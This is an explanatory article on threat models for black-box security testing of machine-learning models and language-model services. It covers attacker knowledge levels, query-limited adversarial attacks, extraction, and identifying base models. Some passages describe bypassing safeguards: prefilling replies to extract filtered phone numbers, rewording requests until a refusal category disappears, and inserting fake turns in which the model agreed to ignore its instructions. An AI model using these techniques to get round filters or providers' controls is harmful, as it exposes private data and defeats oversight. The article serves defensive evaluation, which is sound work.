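# What to assume an attacker knows when testing a machine-learning model as a black box

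## What a black-box security evaluation assumes about the attacker

A black-box security evaluation tests a machine-learning model against an attacker who can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see inside it. Companies that sell predictions or generated text online often keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output) on their own servers, so this attacker resembles a malicious customer. The evaluator tries the attack before a real attacker does and reports how far it got.

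Ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the data a model meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data its developers collected, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017). Their paper, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, therefore treats security evaluation as a what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates attacks before deployment and measures how much each one reduces performance. The alternative is to wait for attacks and then react, as the makers of spam filters did. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that extracted the text, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat that software.

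Nor does it help much to run more random tests. A system that fails on one input in a billion will pass a million random trials with a probability of about 99.9%, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, yet an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. For attacks that alter an input x with correct label y, they write the quantity of interest as an average of worst cases:

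E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over every x′ that differs from x by less than ε

Here f is the model, L measures how wrong its output is, and ε limits how much the attacker may change. Evaluators can rarely compute the maximum exactly, so they use the best attack they can find instead. How far the measured robustness can be trusted therefore depends on how good their search was.

The formula also specifies which changes the attacker is allowed to make. This is part of a threat model, which is the full set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one the claim that a model is secure is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if, for example, the attacker can flip bits in the stored weights, since that would defeat any model. A failed attack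 is therefore evidence of security only against the attacker the evaluator described, and a stronger attacker needs a new test.

### Four attack goals

An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model get it wrong. For example, a criminal pads a malicious program with instructions that never run, and a malware detector labels the file harmless. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's outputs to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour, as when a rival firm sends thousands of loan applications to a credit-scoring service and trains its own model on the scores. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. An insurer might test whether a cancer clinic trained its model on a particular patient's file, and so learn the diagnosis. In training-data extraction, the attacker makes the model reproduce the records themselves, for example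 by typing the opening of a private email so that a language model continues it with the sender's real phone number.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies adversarial examples as violations of integrity and the other three as compromises of privacy. Protection against one goal does not necessarily extend to another, even within the privacy group, so calling a model "private" tells readers little unless the evaluator names the goal. For example, differential privacy, a family of methods that restrict how much any single record can influence the trained model, limits the success of membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the data.

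### From white-box to no-box access

White-box access means full knowledge of the target model (the deployed model being tested), including its weights. An attacker can use the weights to calculate which direction of change to an input shifts the output most, then change the input in small steps in that direction.

Black-box access lets an attacker only send inputs to the target model and see what its interface returns. The attacker must find a good direction by trial or work on a surrogate, a local model used in place of the target. Attacks built on a surrogate often succeed against the target too, which researchers call transfer. Black-box access, though limited, has been enough for all four goals for about a decade. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security), sorted the attacks of the time by access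 and included black-box examples for each goal.

Grey-box access is black-box access plus partial knowledge, such as the target's architecture or the public model its developers built on. No-box access is the most restricted kind, in which the attacker has no interaction with the target before delivering the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's scanner but cannot query it. The survey also subdivides query access by what the interface returns.

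An attacker who cannot query a model can still do harm. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) used no queries, none of the target's training data and no large pre-trained model. For each attack on a face-recognition system, they had ten photographs. An ordinary classifier memorises a set that small, so they trained a network to redraw every photograph as one fixed picture of its class, which forces the network to learn what separates the two classes. They then calculated pixel changes that disrupted this network and sent the altered photographs to Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%. This result covers only one system in 2020, but it suggests that closing the interface to strangers is not enough to prevent attacks.

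"No-box" also covers attackers with rather different resources. The attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) makes no queries either, but has a data set similar to the target's training data and knows the class of functions to which the target belongs. The four names mix what an attacker knows with what an attacker can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who work together, rates knowledge of the model and interaction with it on separate scales. The interaction scale has four levels: no queries, one query, a fixed number of queries, and unlimited queries. Separate scales make it easier to see that an attacker with no queries and a closely related model on a laptop may be more dangerous than one with a thousand queries and no such model.

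Papers also define "white-box" differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data, even a summary of the data. Carlini and colleagues use the term only for complete knowledge and count access to the training data as a kind of black-box access. The same attacker can therefore be white-box in one paper and black-box in another, so a reader should look for the list of what the attacker had before relying on the label.

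### Why so many attackers hold part of the model

Grey-box knowledge has become easy to get because of how developers build models. They begin with pre-training, which is long, expensive training on a very large, general data set. A language model is pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set. The pre-trained model is called the base model, and a model made by training it further is called a downstream model.

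According to NIST, a small number of pre-trained models commonly support a wide range of generative AI applications, and some developers publish the weights of those models for anyone to reuse. Companies reuse them mostly to save effort. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems* lists the work of collecting and cleaning data, training big models from scratch and finding new architectures, and warns that reuse improves an attacker's chances of a successful white-box attack. The 2026 survey of colluding attackers gives downloaded public models as its example of white-box access, which is accurate for the base model. If the company keeps its fine-tuned weights private, the attacker knows the base model completely but not what fine-tuning changed, so the access is grey-box.

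Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model (one whose weights the developer has published), fine-tunes it on private customer-support records and sells access through an interface. Each reply contains text and, for each token position, the log-probabilities (logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. A customer who knows nothing else has black-box access. If she learns from a job advertisement which open-weight model the company used, she has grey-box access, even though the interface has not changed. She may want to phrase a request so that the model answers it wrongly, copy the model so she can stop paying for it, find out whether a particular person's complaint was in the support records, or read that complaint.

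### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

The practice of grading attackers by what they know comes from research on spam filters and malware detectors. Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote that earlier researchers had discussed the attacker's knowledge case by case. They proposed a checklist covering the training data, the features (the measurements that represent each input), the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives to queries.

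*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) uses the checklist to define two attackers and tests them against detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained detector and changes a malicious file to minimize the detector's score, g(x), while keeping the file within a set distance of the original. The attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained detector nor its training data. She gathers similar files, has the target label them if it gives such feedback, trains a surrogate on them, and lowers the surrogate's score, ĝ(x), in the hope that g(x) also falls.

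In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli added a zero-knowledge level and matched the levels of attacker knowledge to the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box. "Substitute" in the table means that the attacker has only something similar to the original.

| Level | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
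| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute | Estimated |

An attacker with "zero" knowledge of a model still knows something about it. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that its developers trained it on animal pictures and that its inputs are pixels. The attacker even needs some understanding of the features to succeed. For example, if a malware detector works by running programs and watching them, adding code that never runs will not change its result.

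The top row is the least realistic but still useful. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that an attacker is unlikely to learn the trained parameters, but includes the case as an upper limit on the damage, for comparison with weaker attackers. Biggio's keynote slides from sAIfer Lab (2025) still classify attackers by what they know, as white-box or black-box, with queries and transfer as the two black-box routes. But the table has no column for a public base model. Its grey-box attacker must estimate the parameters from data, whereas the support company's customer can start from the same weights the company did.

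### Kerckhoffs' principle

"Zero knowledge" has a second meaning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses it to describe an attacker who does not know that a defence exists. One defence that Carlini and Wagner tested was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra output class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the attacks they had built against the undefended classifier, so it would have looked nearly perfect if they had run only that test. When they aimed the same attack method at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to grow by only about 10%.

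Carlini and a group of colleagues that did not include Wagner later wrote that there is no justification for studying the unaware attacker, and that Carlini and Wagner regretted not saying so in their 2017 paper. Their rule comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 principle of cryptography that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows how it works. In machine learning, this means that an evaluator cannot assume that the design of a defence is secret, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly extend this to black-box threat models. A defence may keep a few secrets of the kind that cryptographers call keys. In the support company's case, the simulated attacker does not get the fine-tuned weights, but if the company filters the model's replies, the evaluator tells her that the filter exists and how it works.

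Carlini and colleagues also state that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not vice versa. Robustness here means withstanding the best possible attack. Surviving the white-box attacks that an evaluator ran is weaker evidence, because some defences spoil the gradients (the directions that white-box attacks follow) without removing the model's errors. An attacker who only queries the model for labels can get past these defences.

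### The evaluator's access and the attacker's access

"White-box" and "black-box" can describe the attacker in the threat model or the person running the test, and the two seldom have the same access. A survey of defences against backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training), *SoK* (2025), uses one label for both the attacker and the defender, who each have full access under "white-box" and very little under "black-box". This usage leaves no simple name for the most common arrangement in security testing, in which a well-informed evaluator simulates a poorly informed attacker.

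In the PDF study, the researchers had the complete detectors but restricted their limited-knowledge attacker to a surrogate, and they could vary how much data she had to train it. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on separate data, attacked it with full access to its parameters, and then checked whether the results worked on the original.

Privacy tests require even more access, because someone has to know which records were in the training data to score guesses about membership. NIST describes audits in which the evaluator adds easily recognised artificial records, called canaries, to the training set and then measures their presence in the model's output. A customer of the support company could hardly add such records to its private files. The evaluator adds canaries to get a better estimate of the leakage, and has to report separately how much of it an outsider could exploit.

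An evaluator can assume that the attacker has too much access or too little. An employee who computes an attack directly on the fine-tuned weights and reports its success rate as a black-box result overstates what a customer could do. A consultant who uses only a customer account and never downloads the base model tests a weaker attacker than the company should expect, so her failure to break in is poor evidence of safety. The report on the support company should therefore state that the evaluator held the fine-tuned weights and the support records, while the simulated attacker had a customer account, the published base weights and a description of the filter.

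## Describing what the interface lets an attacker do and see

The term "black-box access" covers very different interfaces. One service might return a single label for each photograph a customer uploads, while another returns a probability for every possible label and accepts a million requests a day. The term leaves out most of what determines which attacks will work and how much effort they will take, so an evaluator should instead describe what the attacker can send, what the service returns, how many queries she can make and what data she starts with.

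### Limits on queries, scores and labels

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) started with a generous definition of black-box access, where the attacker can send any image and receive the model's probability for every class. They argued that commercial services are usually more restrictive, and described three settings.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker can afford only a limited number of queries. Clarifai's detector of unsafe images, for example, cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. In the partial-information setting, the interface returns scores for only the top k classes. Google Cloud Vision did this, though the number of labels varied by image and the scores did not add up to one. In the label-only setting, the attacker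 sees a ranked list of labels without scores, as in Google Photos.

Each setting needs a different attack. When the attacker can see every probability, she can estimate the gradient by adding random noise to the image, subtracting the same noise, and comparing the two answers:

g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [ P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

Here x is the image, y is the class the attacker wants, each uᵢ is one of n random noise patterns, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If adding a pattern raises the probability of y, the estimate g moves towards that pattern. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction of g and repeats.

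This fails if the interface shows only the top scores, because the list for a photograph of skiers won't include "dog" and the attacker has no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, keeping "dog" in the list throughout. When the interface showed no scores, they sent many slightly noisy copies of an image and used how often the copies kept the label as a substitute for the label's probability.

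They tested the three attacks on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Each attack was targeted, meaning it had to make the model give one particular wrong answer, and it could not change any pixel by more than ε = 0.05. The last column of the results table shows the median number of queries multiplied by Clarifai's price.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
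|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |

Hiding all but the top probability meant the attack needed about four times as many queries. Hiding that probability too, so that the attacker saw only the label, multiplied the number by about another 54, but neither change prevented the attack. The label-only figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues also made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog, with a score of 91%, although they had to allow changes to the image twice as large as in the other tests and did not have a full list of the service's labels.

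### Four questions about the attacker

The survey of image-classifier attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues, *SoK*, sorts them by the answers to four questions.

1. Can the attacker query the target and use the answers to choose her next query? Some attackers can do so without limit, for example when they have an encrypted copy of the model running on their own hardware.
2. What does the interface return? It may give only the predicted label, the scores of the top k labels, or the scores of all labels.
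3. How closely does the attacker's data resemble the target's training data? The two may have nothing in common, overlap partly in their images or labels, or come from the same source.
4. Does she have enough data to train a useful model of her own?

The survey treats access to public pre-trained models as an additional axis. The four main questions give 24 combinations, and the table shows which ones the surveyed attacks cover. Attackers with no data appear in the first row.

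| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| No overlap, plenty | None | None | None | None |
| Partial overlap, too little to train on | Studied | None | None | Studied |
| Partial overlap, plenty | None | None | None | None |
| Same source, too little to train on | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |
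| Same source, plenty | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |

Half of the cells are empty, including some of the most realistic cases. Most commercial interfaces return top-k scores, but only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for them. Google Cloud Vision, for example, chooses from tens of thousands of labels, and an ordinary customer has no use for a score for each one. The two rows in which the attacker has plenty of data somewhat different from the training data are empty. Such data is easy to get, since anyone can download millions of photographs, while few people can get more images from the hospital whose scans trained a medical classifier.

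Researchers have probably favoured the other cells for convenience. A public data set gives the experimenter training data from the same source as the target's, and a model running on the experimenter's computer returns every score. Suya and colleagues suspect that the gaps also reflect technical difficulty, because methods that need all the scores are hard to adapt to an interface that returns only a few.

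The survey covers papers up to 2023, so researchers may have filled some of these cells since. According to the survey, there is also little evidence about how well lessons from image classifiers carry over to areas such as malware detection. But an evaluator whose target falls in an empty cell should still expect to adapt an attack rather than pick an established one. A low success rate there may only mean that nobody has yet developed a good attack for that setting.

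### More feedback does not guarantee a stronger test

To test how difficult the top-k setting is, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps the ones that help. The standard Square attack needs the target class's score at every step. The adapted version borrows the idea of starting from an image of the target class and moving towards the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues' rule for deciding when to move closer did not work for Square, so Suya and colleagues wrote a new one that halves the required score after ten unsuccessful steps in a row.

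Three targeted attacks were compared with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top score visible. The adapted Square attack reached a success rate of over 30%. It did much better than NES, an earlier attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. But it usually did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

Seeing a score cannot make an attacker weaker, because she can always ignore it and run SignFlip herself. The experiment could compare only existing attacks, and researchers had worked much harder on attacks that use only labels than on those that use top-k scores. Scores can help a great deal. When the interface returned all of them, the best attacks succeeded almost every time within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

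An evaluator who runs only the attack that seems to best match the interface may underestimate the danger. If the interface returns the top score, she should also run label-only attacks and report whichever attack does best. If a score-based attack succeeds, the provider should be careful about responding by removing scores from the interface, since SignFlip needs only labels and would work just as well afterwards.

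How many scores an attacker needs also depends on her goal. If any wrong answer will do, the top score is usually enough, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. Attacks designed for interfaces that return every score then work without modification. A report that describes the interface as "top-k" omits important information if it does not say whether its attacks were targeted.

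Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when one attacker has more resources than another. ODS-RGF needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square, but it had four surrogate models and Square had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates. They first built adversarial examples on the surrogates, then used Square only on the images whose examples had failed to transfer. This combination succeeded every time and needed an average of 117 queries.

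### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

A language model's interface has many more settings than an image classifier's. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to describe such an interface. Distillation here is a form of model extraction in which the attacker trains a "student" model on the target's replies. Some defences alter the replies to make them worse training material, and Libon and colleagues found that researchers had tested these defences without fully specifying what the attacker could do.

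Three items, written (Q, D, P), describe the attacker. The query budget Q is the number of calls she can make to the target model. The data budget D is the number of distinct inputs she has available to send. The interface profile P lists the inputs the interface accepts, the processing the provider applies and the outputs it returns. The description doesn't limit what she does on her own computer, such as training the student model or deleting bad replies, because the provider has no control over it.

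Q and D are separate because good prompts and extra calls are not equally easy to get. With Q = 10,000 and D = 2,500, an attacker can collect four replies to every prompt, or accept the first good reply and spend the remaining calls on harder prompts. If the numbers are reversed, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send. The profile can matter as much as either number. In the paper's tests, letting the attacker choose the first word of each reply considerably weakened a defence.

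The description includes D, the number of inputs the attacker can send, but not how closely those inputs resemble the training data. The third question in the Suya taxonomy covers that resemblance, but the taxonomy omits settings such as a chosen first word. An evaluator of a language model needs both the description and the taxonomy, and can use them for all four attack goals, even though Libon and colleagues developed the description for distillation.

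### The parts of an interface profile

The most basic input is the prompt. There may also be a system prompt, text placed before the conversation to give the model standing instructions. Some providers write this text and hide it, while others let customers write their own.

Sampling settings control how the interface chooses each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature. At zero, the interface always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely ones more common. Other settings limit the choice to the most probable tokens, discourage repetition, or end the reply when a particular string appears. An attacker who controls these settings can learn information the provider meant to hide. For example, if she can set the temperature to 1, she can send the same prompt a thousand times and estimate the probability of each first token by counting, even if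 the interface returns no log-probabilities.

Response prefill lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The support company's customer could start a reply with the first line of a complaint. Conversation state covers whether she can build up context over several turns and whether she can edit earlier turns. If her own software sends the whole conversation with each request, she can insert a reply the model never gave, such as an agreement to ignore its instructions.

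The provider may then process the output before the customer sees it. It may block or replace replies that fail a safety or copyright filter, and cut off long replies. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and the provider may return only a summary of this reasoning. Libon and colleagues recommend recording how such processing affects the attacker, whatever the provider's reason. For example, a summary shortens the customer's wait, but it also hides the original reasoning from anyone who wants to train on it.

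The last group covers what the interface returns. Besides text, it may return log-probabilities, either for every token in the vocabulary or for the most likely few. It may also show tool calls, which are the model's requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a customer database. Log-probabilities make query counts from image research a poor guide to language models. A 200-token reply from the support company contains 1,000 log-probabilities, five for each position, whereas a query to an image classifier that shows only the top score returns one number.

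### What large providers currently allow

The biggest providers have closed several of these routes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announce Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic rejects any request to this model that prefills the reply, and tells customers to omit the temperature and related settings. Claude Haiku 5.5, released a month earlier, can return an error if a request prefills the reply or includes those settings, and it omits its reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. On Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, customers can offer the model tools but cannot force it to use one.

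OpenAI also restricts its interface. The reference page for its most capable model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as inputs, text as the only output, and five levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI rejects requests that set this model's temperature, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for calling models from many providers. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI returns only summaries of the reasoning from its earlier o-series models. They also found that DeepSeek still offered prefill in 2026, that all major providers filter content, and that few deployed models return log-probabilities. Many providers once returned them but restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

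A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides what its interface lets users do and see, and may allow things that the large providers block. An evaluator should therefore not assume that the support company's interface resembles Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Customers of the same model may have different access. When a customer sends a model's reasoning back to it, Anthropic checks, for its newer models, whether the customer has edited earlier parts of the conversation. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies this check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 but not to older ones, so an evaluator with a new account would miss what an attacker with an old one could do. Access can also depend on the platform. With Claude Fable 5.2, for example, Amazon's Bedrock service accepts an older computer-use tool that every other platform rejects.

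The parts of a profile can affect one another. Anthropic adds a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, to text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns that the watermark may be missing if the customer changes the temperature. Filters can also reveal information. When Claude Fable 5.1 declines a request, the response includes the category of the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An attacker can treat that category as a label and reword her request until it changes or disappears.

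Public documentation may also be incomplete. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which revealed that the interface to Anthropic's programming assistant could add fake tool definitions to the system prompt without notifying the user. An outside evaluator could easily miss such a measure. A company testing its own model can read the code, and under Kerckhoffs' principle it should assume that the attacker knows about the measure too.

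### A profile for the support company

Suppose the support company has left most of these settings open. Its interface profile might look like this.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Written by the company and hidden from customers |
| Sampling settings | Customers choose the temperature and the strings that end a reply |
| Response prefill | Allowed |
| Conversation state | Customers send the whole conversation each time and can edit earlier turns |
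| Filtering | A filter removes phone numbers and email addresses from replies |
| Length limit | 500 tokens per reply |
| Summarised reasoning | None, because the model writes no separate reasoning |
| Log-probabilities | The five most likely tokens at each position |
| Tool calls | None |

The evaluator should check each entry by sending requests and also test combinations of settings. For example, the filter may remove a phone number from the text while the interface still returns the log-probabilities for the original tokens. A customer could then read the number from the list of likely tokens. She could also use prefill to begin a reply with "You can reach Mr Harris on" and look at the five most likely continuations.

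The profile also helps the evaluator choose which attacks to run. The customer can query the model as she goes and sees top-k scores with k = 5. She can write realistic support questions, but not enough to train a useful model from scratch, so her data partly overlaps with the company's. For an image classifier, that combination is one of the empty cells in the taxonomy. If she wants the model to answer a request wrongly, the evaluator should try both attacks that use only the text of the reply and attacks that use the log-probabilities, and count the best result.

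## Listing the models and data an attacker already has

An interface profile covers only what passes between the attacker and the target. An attacker who has downloaded the target's base model can also work on her own computer, where she pays the provider nothing and leaves no trace in its logs. The evaluator therefore needs to list the relevant models and data that an outsider can get and note how closely each matches what the target uses.

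Much of this list depends on how developers reuse models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, explain that a developer can fine-tune all of a base model's layers or only some of them, and that fine-tuning only some is more practical for large models. If the developer does that, anyone with the base model has an exact copy of the unchanged layers. Models can also inherit parts over several generations. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, combines the image encoder of a public model called CLIP with the language model Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. An evaluator testing a service built on LLaVA should list all four models.

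| Item | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Gradients for designing attacks offline, and a baseline that shows how fine-tuning changed the target's replies |
| Image encoder (turns a picture into numbers the model can use) | A way to find small changes to a picture that alter what the rest of the model receives |
| Image decoder (turns a generator's internal numbers into a picture) | A copy of the last step in making the target's images |
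| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | The exact units in which the target reads text and reports log-probabilities |
| Public training sets | Material for training surrogates, and records known to be in the base model's training data |
| Published training recipe | Instructions for fine-tuning a surrogate in the same way as the target |
| Released adapters (small files of changes to a base model) | Examples of what fine-tuning does to this base model |
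| Sibling models (others made from the same base) | Practice targets for checking whether an attack works across the family |

The base weights are probably the most valuable item. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). They found that having the base weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the target.

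### Private data inside a public model

An attacker with no data can still benefit from data someone else collected. Suppose a company trains a model on a million private chest X-rays and publishes the weights. An attacker who has none of the X-rays can download the model and use it as a surrogate to attack a hospital's classifier of similar scans.

If an attack uses only a public pre-trained model, *SoK*, the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, counts the attacker's own data as zero. It judges overlap with the target's training data by the private data used to train the public model. The stranger therefore belongs in the row for data from the same source, even though she has no X-rays. Another attacker with no images, whose only model was trained on holiday photographs, belongs in the row for no overlap. The survey reports that attacks work better when the surrogate's data partly overlaps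 with the target's than when there is no overlap.

An evaluator who describes an attacker as having no data should also state which models the attacker can download and what is known about those models' training data. The survey warns that suitable public models may not exist in security-critical areas.

### Finding out which base model a service uses

The attacker can use these items only if she knows which ones apply. Companies often name the base model in their documentation or job advertisements, and some licences require them to credit it. If she finds nothing, she can ask the model, but its answer is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can correctly name themselves, and that those that can usually give only the family, not the version. Some give the wrong name, often because their developers trained them on text from other companies'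 models. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, answered that it was GPT-3. A provider can also use the system prompt to give the model a false name.

A better approach is fingerprinting, which identifies a model by characteristics it already has. *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains that, unlike watermarking, fingerprinting needs no added signal.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, developed a method for image classifiers that return only a label. They assumed that the developer had copied the early layers of a public "teacher" model and trained new final layers on top. For each candidate teacher, they took an ordinary photograph x and searched for a second image x′ that produces nearly the same output from the copied layers, F:

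x′ = the image that minimizes ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

The image x′ may look like noise to a person. If the target contains F, its final layers receive almost the same numbers for both images, so it usually gives them the same label. A target built on another teacher is less likely to do so. The attacker sends many such pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the most matching labels, or none if that number is below a threshold.

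With seven candidates, Chen and colleagues identified the teacher of all 126 classifiers whose copied layers had stayed frozen. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 queries, were enough. The method was less reliable when none of the candidates was the teacher. It wrongly named a teacher for 5 of 18 classifiers whose teacher was not among the candidates, and for 5 of 36 trained from scratch. Accuracy also tended to fall as fine-tuning changed more of the copied layers.

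The teacher is harder to identify when the target has few labels, because labels often match by chance. For three classifiers with two labels, "dog" and "cat", pairs made for the wrong teacher matched 66%, 76% and 86% of the time. For classifiers with 100 labels, such pairs matched between 4% and 13% of the time.

### Identifying a language model from its replies

Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay consistent for each model when an application changes the system prompt or temperature. They started with about 50 questions and kept the eight that worked best together. The candidates included questions about who made the model, requests for help with something harmful (because models word their refusals differently) and sentences that mix several languages.

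One classifier was trained on the answers of 42 models in simulated applications. In applications with different settings, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time after eight questions and about 90% after three. Another version compares the answers with a database of signatures, so users can add models without retraining it. This version was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% for models added afterwards.

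Blocking the obvious questions helps only against an attacker who doesn't adapt. When the simulated provider replaced replies that named a model or contained a standard refusal, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than half. A new set of questions, chosen to prompt neither kind of reply, restored most of the lost accuracy.

LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of it. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants a surrogate, since both models belong to the same family. But the support company's private model will not be in anyone's database, so the company's customer would instead need to find out which public model it came from.

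Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, address that question directly. Their method sends the target g and a candidate parent f the same T prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and compares only the first token of each reply. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the tokens agree:

μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts x for which f(x) = g(x))

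No fixed level of agreement μ proves that the target descends from the candidate, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The method therefore also measures the target's agreement with a set of control models. Suppose the target agrees with the candidate on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. A statistical test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The method names the candidate only if it agrees with the target significantly more often than every other model in the comparison does.

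Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of public models. Collection A has 100 derived models and 10 possible parents, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Collection B has 383 derived models and 57 possible parents, each with under 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the method found.

| Prompts | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
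|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test found more parents but also produced more false matches, because it began to detect small similarities between models that were not parent and child. The test was about as accurate with 500 prompts on which the public models disagreed most as with 3,000 random ones. The attacker can run the public models herself, so only the prompts she sends to the target count towards her query budget.

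Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell below 10% on collection B, partly because general-purpose models are a poor comparison for a specialised one. The tests assumed that developers were not trying to hide a model's origin.

### Newer methods and what their errors mean

In 2025, *Reading Between the Lines* described inferring a model's lineage from its outputs alone as difficult. Two methods from 2026 take different approaches to the problem.

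*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a set of likely ancestors for a target model, since a model may descend from several others in succession. The method checks whether the candidate closest to the target is closer than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest, stopping when a check fails. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. A mathematical guarantee limits the rate of missed ancestors, but it holds only for large numbers of prompts and cannot cover an ancestor that is missing from the candidate list. The test models had at most 3 billion parameters.

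Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, identify a model's parent from its answer probabilities instead of its text. They ask each model 971 multiple-choice questions, repeat each question with 13 small edits, to format or wording for example, and record how each edit shifts the probabilities of answers A, B, C and D. For any two models, they select the 25 questions on which both models' probabilities shift most and compare the directions of the shifts. The method picked the documented parent of all 22 models tested, from up to 19 candidates, while LLMmap found 5.

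LLMmap was designed to recognise versions, so this comparison tests it on a different task. The new method also had better information and needed 13,594 inputs per model, against LLMmap's eight. Even then, relatives were hard to tell apart. True parents always scored higher than models from unrelated families, but a randomly chosen parent pair outscored a randomly chosen pair of other relatives only about 90% of the time. The support company's customer could try the method, though the five log-probabilities she receives may not always include all four letters.

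These error rates matter less to an attacker, who can try the next candidate after a wrong guess, than to the intended users of Nikolić and colleagues' test. Those users include companies deciding whether to sue over a broken licence, for whom a false accusation is expensive. An evaluator should therefore assume that the attacker knows the base model if it is public. If the model's owner tries to identify the base model from outside and fails, that is weak evidence that it will stay secret, especially since a former employee could name it.

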